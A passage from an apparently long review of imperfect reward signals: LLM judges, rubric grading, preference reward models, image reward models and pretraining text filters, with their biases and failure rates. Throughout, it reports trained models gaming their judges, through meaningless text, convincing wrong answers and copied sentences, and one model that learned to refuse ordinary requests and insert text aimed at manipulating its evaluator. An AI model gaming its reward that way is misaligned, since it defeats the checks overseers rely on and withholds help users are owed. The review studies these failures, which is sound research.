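Four of the seven runs with a second opinion scored about two to four points higher than with rules only. The gain was largest in science, where the rules rejected the most right answers. The other three runs gained little or got worse, and all used the judge the team had fine-tuned. On a fixed set of examples, this judge accepted 62% of the right answers, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong. But after about 450 training steps on the first dataset,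 its rewards surged while the rewards GPT-4o would have given fell, because the trained model had learned to submit meaningless text that the judge accepted.

The unmodified judge had similar weaknesses. When Huang and colleagues attacked it, six kinds of attack succeeded between 5% and 26% of the time, but the trained model never exploited it. They suspect the model was too weak to discover how. A different checker, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, resisted nearly all of the same attacks. When they trained a model with this checker, the checker's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

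### Wrong answers that become more convincing

A model can also exploit a judge with ordinary-looking wrong answers. Zhou had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each school mathematics question and judge them without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou also prevented the model from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, accuracy was still about 20%, but the judge accepted 94% of all answers, up from 72%, and 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%.

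Judges not used in the training also accepted these wrong answers more often, with acceptance rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge. The wrong answers that the original judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and were well organised but had arithmetic errors. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the judge did not become more lenient, and accuracy rose by about three points.

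The difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy follows from the two error rates:

gap = (share of wrong answers × false positive rate) − (share of right answers × false negative rate).

The gap therefore cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers, so a small gap does not mean the judge is reliable on them.

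The judge could have caught most of these errors, since it solved 93% of the questions when it worked them out itself. Telling it to recompute the answer helped little, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only 1%. Zhou then trained a model with a judge that solved each question without seeing the model's answer. That judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers checked, but the model's accuracy still did not improve. The method needs a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, the method made a small judge worse because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

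### How much a better judge helps

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the same kind of mathematics, using GRPO without a KL penalty and several judges that had no answer key. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which answered 33% of test questions correctly before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Accuracy after 150 steps |
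|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Within each family, the model exploited the larger judge less, but the amount of exploitation differed greatly between judges of similar size from different families. The best judge mainly prevented damage, and average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of a model with a judge. Training on the correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not detectably improve the smaller model's. The judges can therefore explain why the smaller model got worse, but not why it failed to improve.

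Many of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with a single mistake. In one, every step was right except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Accuracy on the training questions rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings, so the training logs could give a false impression of progress. In the four pairings that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the models giving their most likely answer more consistently, though that answer was right about as often as before.

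Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance contradict the theory that exploitation depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the trained model's. In one, the ability gap was wider between the 0.5B model and its 3B judge than between the 1.5B model and its 7B judge, yet the 0.5B model learned to exploit its judge 3.5 times sooner. How well a judge separated right from wrong answers at the start predicted the extent of exploitation better than the ability gap did, with a rank correlation of −0.69. But 12 pairings are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

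### Rubric criteria credited by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues studied rubric rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. They compared several candidate judges with the majority verdict of a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table gives each judge's errors as a share of all its verdicts on single criteria.

| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
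|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. When they used the weak judge to train larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rise on medical questions was nearly the same.

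Part of the rise could have occurred because the model was running out of real improvements to make, which would make mistakes a larger share of any new credit. But with the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end. Each setting had only one run, and the panel members may share some of the judges' mistakes.

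The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both judges credited answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required content unstated or discussed a related topic without making the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) also found that judges credited absent information in medical tasks, with and without images. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers could earn high scores by asserting that they were correct. Self-praise had a similar effect in CHERRL, where Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded it. To measure the effect of these assertions, *OPD Before RL* had the judge regrade such answers and quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited.

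Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They sampled answers from the model when it was given the rubric, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write answers that meet the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score gave no such warning, because it kept rising almost to the end of the run.

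### Faults in the rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still make the model worse. After training with the strong medical judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel members compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

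The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and 9% to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided certain faults. Listing the facts a good answer needs is easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with reweighted rubrics, so they could not confirm that the imbalance caused the decline.

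*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separates the two kinds of fault by having the same judge grade medical answers against two lists of criteria. Training raised scores on criteria for how much an answer covered but lowered them on physicians' criteria for whether it was appropriate. One answer about a baby's fever was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The judge's own errors also grew. Of the physicians' criteria that another model marked as failed, a judge from the same family as the training judge marked nearly half as met after training, compared with about a quarter before.

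The same problem occurs with a single criterion in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Developers can reward such a system for faithfulness, the share of its sentences that a checker finds supported by the documents. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models raise this score by copying sentences from their sources. The checker correctly marks the copied sentences as fully supported, but the user wanted an explanation.

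The obvious fixes for copying caused other problems. A KL penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. A penalty for copying made the model decline most questions. All the standard methods raised the faithfulness score, yet two LLM judges that compared whole answers preferred none of them to the original model. The study's own method, which credits sentences the model wrote itself, did better than these but only matched the original model.

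### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before it gives a score may be harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues tested this with judges based on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the judges to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, which also served as the stronger evaluator. Some judges learned to give only a score, and others to reproduce the evaluator's reasoning as well. They then used the judges to train three other models to follow a wide range of instructions.

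Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. The judge's scores approached the maximum of 9 while the evaluator's scores fell. With larger judges, the exploitation came later and the evaluator's scores peaked higher. Giving a non-reasoning judge detailed rubrics written by the evaluator did not prevent the exploitation.

With reasoning judges, the evaluator's scores also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then faster. One model trained this way, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text intended to influence the judge. Liu and colleagues found this behaviour in all 100 answers they examined. The evaluator gave these answers high scores, and several changes to its instructions did not help it recognise the manipulation.

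The same model also did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers to a different set of requests. It beat the benchmark's reference model about 90% of the time in creative writing, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. The other two trained models did not do as well. To detect exploitation, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for a growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. This method misses exploitation that fools both judges, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

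The reasoning judges may have learned the evaluator's weaknesses along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without examples of the evaluator's reasoning, models exploited those judges but did not earn high scores from the evaluator. Models also exploited judges more severely when the judges imitated brief reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, than when they reasoned for about 980 tokens.

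Huang and colleagues' most robust checker did not write out any reasoning, which seems to contradict the idea that reasoning helps. But their checkers compared a short answer with a key, while Liu and colleagues' judges assessed whole responses. In both studies, models exploited some of the judges that reasoned.

### When an imperfect judge is good enough

Despite these failures, imperfect judges often improve models. Huang and colleagues got their best results from a judge with known weaknesses, and the HealthBench score rose throughout training with Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge. Gupta and Joshi report that when Plesner and colleagues trained on programming problems with language models as judges, scores plateaued at 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter judge but reached 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge.

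An LLM judge is especially useful when the alternative rejects many correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared rule-based and LLM checkers in training and found that a strong LLM checker mattered most when answers were hard to verify. On competition mathematics, where many answers are plain numbers, rules can handle most comparisons. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the judge had the answer key and could only overturn the rules' rejections, so the rules decided most cases.

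An inaccurate judge can also be harmless if it ranks answers correctly, because GRPO responds only to differences within a group. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this on tasks where a program could compute the exact reward. It compared training on that reward with training on seven faulty versions, each corrupting one stage of the scoring. Faults that preserved the ranking of answers, including those of an LLM judge, did no harm. Overly optimistic checkers caused the damage, and one of them lowered the true reward in every repeated run.

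Even if a judge ranks answers correctly at the start, training can fail because it may lead the model to kinds of answers that the judge ranks wrongly. Stopping early can help. Mahmoud and colleagues' model was better at step 200 than at the end, even with the weak judge. The right time to stop can also differ between runs with the same judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers within about 170 steps. In Zhou's experiments, a Gemma model learned to exploit the judge in three of five runs. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train with.

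## Reward models trained on preferences

A reward model learns what to reward from comparisons between answers, whereas an LLM judge follows written instructions. Any trait that the preferred answers tend to share can become part of the reward model's score, even if nobody chose the answers for that trait.

### How comparisons become scores

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Most then train it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the difference between two answers' scores, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that A wins the comparison:

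P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training reduces the average of the following loss over all comparisons:

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer).

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected answer scores 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a question would not change the probability or the loss.

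The loss depends only on which answer annotators chose, so a reward model can learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies the reason for their choice. Suppose annotators always choose the accurate answer, which is 100 words longer than the other in 70% of pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest. A network that can detect length but cannot check the facts minimizes the loss by giving the longer answer a 70% chance of winning. To do this, it must score the longer answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, even though no annotator cared about length.

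The network still rewards length even if it can partly recognise accuracy. Suppose it also detects a sign of accuracy, such as a cited source, that points to the right answer in 80% of pairs regardless of length. The best fit gives this sign log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, and length keeps its 0.85. That is sensible for these comparisons, because length is evidence of accuracy in them. But if the score keeps rising at the same rate, an answer 200 words longer gains about 1.7 points, which outweighs the sign of accuracy, and a model in training can add words far more easily than it can become more accurate.

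### Why the true reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model's score. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" judge labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against these smaller reward models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one.

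Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of distance from the starting model that a KL penalty limits. The true reward R, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects the early gain and β the damage that builds up with distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n would reach its highest true reward at d = 2, or about 150 answers to pick from. At d = 4 the gain would be gone, while the reward model's own score would still be rising. In reinforcement learning the decline comes later, because log d grows more slowly than d. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and reward models of any size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

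Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model's scores cannot explain the decline. If the score is the true reward plus such noise, choosing higher scores always raises the expected true reward, though by less than the score rises. When the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but not at lengths the data never covered. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

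A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. At a given distance, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but reached its peak at nearly the same distance.

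Later research found similar curves without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO also makes answers worse when the model moves too far from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest achievable true reward grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They treat answer quality as random draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, and the expected best of m such draws grows roughly with √(2 log m).

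They tested this with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely. If the formula held beyond that range, repeating the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well but would give 150 million, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The growth was still slow when random noise reversed a third of the labels. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and did not train one. In both studies the gold judge is also a reward model, so any bias it has counts as part of the true reward.

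### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for particular biases. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 rankings, and the fifth was an older model based on a small network called DeBERTa. They also tried to remove the biases without retraining the models.

| Bias | Before correction | After correction |
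|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones marked down long correct answers | Much smaller |
| Confidence | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt | Smaller in all five |
| Position | Results varied by 2–28% with the place of the correct answer in a list | Smaller in three |
| Sycophancy | The reward models sided with a user's wrong answer on 24–63% of questions they could otherwise judge correctly | No improvement without a cost elsewhere |
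| Model style | Scores were weakly related to how much an answer resembled a particular language model's writing | Not suited to this correction, in the team's view |

Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can create a bias toward concise ones. The developers of the newer models had selected their training data for this purpose, but some of these models scored a concise wrong answer to a school mathematics question above a wordy correct one.

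The correction uses the list of numbers with which the network represents an answer just before scoring it. To correct for length, Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over wordy correct answers and subtracted the average for concise correct answers to the same questions. The result is a direction in which wordy and concise answers differ. The correction removes each answer's component along that direction:

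corrected h = h − (p · h)p,

where h is the answer's list of numbers and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. On the varied answers of RewardBench 2, this cut the older model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Correcting for length, confidence and position together lowered average accuracy on that test only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Removing a direction can also discard useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which confidence level the reward model scored highest. For one reward model, full correction raised the correlation between that level and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because the direction also reflected justified confidence.

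Sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025, is a harder case of the same problem. Agreeing with a user is correct when the user is right. Removing a single direction from the reward models' internal representations could not eliminate undeserved agreement while keeping the deserved kind, because the models did not represent the two separately enough.

### African American English

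Several reward models have something close to the dialect blind spot. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on African American Language (also called African American English). They used rules to translate 1,843 test items from mainstream English, then checked whether each reward model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell in all 17, by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 12.

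Some of the new errors concerned safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a number. After translation changed the prompt to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model scored the answer with the number higher.

All 17 reward models also gave lower scores to answers translated into African American Language than to the originals, even when the prompt was in African American Language too. Training on such scores would reward a model for replying in mainstream English. But awkward translation may partly explain the lower scores. Speakers had given social media posts translated with one of the two sets of rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference.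 Those texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models rarely score, so neither test settles how reward models would score a fluent answer in the dialect.

### Annotators, data and the network beneath

Annotators may have marked down African American Language, or the preference data may contain too little of it for a reward model to learn which answers are better. Mire and colleagues found little of the dialect in common preference datasets, which supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first. Public datasets rarely document who annotated them.

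Some errors start with unreliable labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a DeBERTa reward model trained partly on 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic. The model contradicted 26% of the human labels in that dataset, even after training on them. An earlier version, trained without the dataset, contradicted 43%. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions agreed with it, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Many of the disputed labels may therefore be mistakes or close calls, though GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also be making the same mistakes.

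Revel and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of an answer contributed to its score, holding the other features constant. Before training on the dataset, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, as the developers intended. But eloquence still added 0.81 points, down from 1.40 before training.

A reward model can also inherit preferences from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Google's Gemma models to words about love and relationships. An earlier study by some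 of the same researchers tested two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. The Llama version gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "Love".

To test the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped closing. More data made the final gap smaller, but overcoming it took about 100,000 comparisons. After that many, reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones. The language models showed the same leanings in the probabilities they gave these words before any fine-tuning.

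These experiments are strong evidence that pretraining affects a reward model's preferences, at least for one-word answers. Christian and colleagues did not train a language model on the resulting scores, and neither did Fein, Mire or Revel and their colleagues. Their studies therefore show that judges have biases, but not which of those biases a trained model would adopt.

### What optimising the score does to pictures

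The effects of a biased score can be seen in the pictures an image generator produces. Many generators turn random noise into a picture that fits a prompt, and developers use reward models to score the result. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues left three generators unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. Differences between the first and last pictures therefore show what the reward model favours.

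With a reward model called PickScore, a classifier marked more pictures as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work. The share rose by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 points for pictures of men. The prompts were ordinary, such as a photo of a Black woman holding a cellphone. As the score rose, some of the women appeared with less clothing or in sexualised poses.

Other reward models changed the apparent race of the people depicted. Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They then raised the reward model's score and classified the pictures again. The table shows the results for 461 pictures that initially showed a Black person.

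| What the optimisation maximised | Still classified as Black | Now classified as White |
|---|---|---|
| HPS, a reward model | 12% | 86% |
| ImageReward, a reward model | 15% | 81% |
| PickScore, a reward model | 91% | 8% |
| Fine detail in the picture, with no reward model | 88% | 10% |

The last row is a control in which the researchers lowered the HPS or ImageReward score instead. About three quarters of the pictures kept their original classification, so altering the noise did not by itself turn most Black people White. Both reward models also gave White people the highest scores on sets of computer-generated pictures that differed mainly in the person's race and gender, even when the accompanying text was an unflattering word such as "dishonest".

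One weakness is that the race classifier relied on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. Optimising for HPS could therefore have affected the classifier's output more than the person's visible appearance. However, the published examples show obvious changes, and ImageReward gave similar results. Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised each picture separately, so a generator trained on these scores might change less than the pictures did.

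### Training on a length bias, and against it

Length bias has the clearest evidence from trained language models. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) compared ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model with training that rewarded only length. The two did about equally well in simulated preference tests. Ordinary training raised the reward mostly by making answers longer, with much smaller gains among answers of similar length. The simulated judges may also have favored long answers, which would make the length-only model look better than it was.

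An obvious remedy is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and one of the reward models from *One Bias After Another*. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four models at each setting for 600 steps on general requests. The table compares the averages without a penalty and with the strongest one.

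| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. The penalty made the model slightly more confident, less accurate, and worse at indicating when it might be wrong. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed the damage. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy.

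Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because removing one way to earn reward pushes the model towards another. Expressing doubt takes extra words, which the length penalty discouraged, and reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the changes, but the reward model's bias towards confidence may not be the only reason. Shorter answers also leave less room for working through a question or qualifying a claim. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help separate these explanations.

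The same penalty could affect other biases. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a preference for brevity could also favour sycophancy. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training runs.

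### Why tests for a single bias miss the shift

Developers usually test a correction to a reward model's scores by checking whether the corrected scores still depend on length in a fixed set of answers. A correction that fits this set exactly will always pass. It may still fail on the answers the trained model goes on to write, because length, confidence and quality may be related differently in them.

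One published correction estimates the overall relationship between answer length and score across many questions and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models on AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same question, however, the four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them this dependence on length was stronger than before. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so the overall figure would mislead a developer who planned to train with GRPO.

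Measuring more features of the same fixed answers doesn't solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues proved that one reward model, with one correction and one test set, can lead to four different outcomes depending on the model that trains on it:

- The answers improve and no other bias changes.
- The answers improve, but another bias changes too.
- Another bias changes and the answers do not improve.
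- The answers get worse without a change in any other bias, because the correction removed something useful.

All four cases give identical results on the test set, even if the developer knows the true reward of each test answer. The proof uses a simplified mathematical setting, so it shows that such a test can fail completely but not how often it does.

To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to optimise a model against the corrected score and examine its new answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using a short training run or best-of-n sampling with at least two different starting models, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. None of the 30 bias-correction papers they reviewed reported all the necessary evidence. Twelve showed that answers improved after optimisation but did not track a stated set of other biases.

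These measurements need care because features often change together. A vague overview may differ from a precise answer in length as well as detail. To separate length from detail, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite vague answers as more precise ones of roughly the same length. Even careful measurements cover only the features a developer thought to include, so they can miss a shift in the trained model towards some other feature.

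## Filters and labels applied to pretraining text

Judges of pretraining data assess text that already exists, so the model in training cannot learn to trigger their errors. It also cannot work around those errors, as models did when a checker rejected English, because it is never trained on the text that a filter removed.

### How developers build a quality classifier

A web crawl contains billions of pages, and having a large language model rate them all would cost too much. Developers often have the large model rate a sample instead, then train a much smaller model to copy the ratings. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, did this in 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public corpus. Llama-3-70B rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a network of about 110 million parameters learned to predict its ratings. The developers kept the pages that scored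 at least 3.

The small model can inherit the large one's errors and add its own. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had three students rate each of 100 pages using the same instructions as a large Llama model. The Llama model's ratings averaged 0.77 points higher than the students'. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most when a language model rewrote them.

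Other developers train the classifier to distinguish a trusted collection of text from ordinary web pages. For the DCLM corpus (2024), the trusted text was plain-language explanations from Reddit and chatbot-style answers, and Olmo 3 used similar text. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes combining the two approaches. Its trusted examples included text that a language model had scored highly and textbook-style text that a language model had written.

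Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first circulated as *The Data-Quality Illusion*), worked out what this second kind of classifier favours. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of trusted and ordinary pages, gives a page the score

s = T / (T + W),

where T is how common that kind of page is in the trusted collection and W is how common it is on the web. Suppose sports reports make up 2% of the trusted collection and 4% of the web, while chemistry articles make up 1% and 0.1%. Sports reports then score 0.33 and chemistry articles 0.91, although the trusted collection contains twice as many sports reports. A kind of page that the collection lacks scores 0, however good it is. The choice of examples can therefore create a blind spot even if nobody mislabels a single page.

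### How a threshold shifts the mix of text

The classifier only produces scores. To turn them into a corpus, developers choose a threshold, which may be a fixed score or a share of pages to keep, such as the top 10%. Suppose a crawl has a million pages, 5% of them in dialect and just as good as the rest, and the filter keeps 10% of standard pages but 4% of dialect ones. The corpus then contains 95,000 standard pages and 2,000 dialect pages, and the share of dialect has fallen from 5% to 2.1%. In general,

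new odds = old odds × (share of dialect pages kept / share of standard pages kept),

where the odds are the number of dialect pages per standard page. Here they fall from 1 in 19 to 1 in 47.5. If several independent filters act in turn, their ratios multiply.

A stricter threshold enlarges the effect of the same bias. Suppose that scores in both groups follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the classifier scores dialect pages half a point too low:

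| Standard pages kept | Dialect pages kept | Share of dialect in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 5.0% |
| 50% | 31% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 1.2% |

These false rejections can't be found in the finished corpus, because the rejected pages aren't in it. In reinforcement learning, a wrongly rejected answer at least appears in the training logs with its score, whereas a wrongly rejected page remains only in the raw crawl, if the developer kept it. An auditor can find bad text that the filter let through by checking the pages that passed, but has to run the filter again, on the crawl or on other text, to measure what it wrongly removes.

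### What audits of filters found

The best-known early audit examined C4, a public corpus that Google built in 2019. Its developers had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. By the formula above, the filter cut the odds of African American English relative to White-aligned English by 38%. These figures depend on a statistical model's estimate of each document's dialect from its words. The filter also removed many inoffensive pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

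In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and applied it to newspapers written by American high-school students. Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The scores did not separate reliable from unreliable news, or acclaimed literature from other literature, so the filter was evidently measuring something other than accuracy or merit.

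In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million website owners' descriptions of themselves and tested ten filters on their pages. Some of the quality classifiers filtered largely by topic. Programs meant to keep only English text also missed English from some parts of the world. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists the loss of good dialect and colloquial text as a risk of quality classifiers.

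Classifiers that copy a language model's ratings have biases of their own. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information, then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a threshold of 3, each classifier rejected the original but admitted the rewritten version for about 5–7% of pages. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose least, but with a threshold of 4 it admitted about 1% of the rewritten pages.

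Some of this rise may be deserved, since a well-organised page can be easier to learn from than a messy one with the same facts. But scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested, and a website owner who wanted to influence future models could rewrite pages in the same way. Even before any rewriting, the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave higher scores to some subjects than others, with science near the top.

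None of these audits involved training a model on the filtered text, so they show what the filters remove or admit, but not how a preference for encyclopedic style, richer neighbourhoods or particular regions would change a model's behaviour.

### What filtered text does to the trained model

The first training comparisons concerned toxicity filters. In 2021, Xu and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including further training on text that a toxicity classifier had passed. The model became worse at predicting text, especially text that was in African American English or mentioned minority groups. They traced this to the data used to train toxicity classifiers, in which dialect and the names of minority groups often occur in examples marked as toxic. Reward models can have a similar bias.

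Welbl and colleagues trained models from scratch on a filtered version of C4 and found that filtering made the models' output less toxic but also made the models worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups. After strong filtering, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the outputs it still marked as toxic, so some of the remaining measured toxicity was classifier error.

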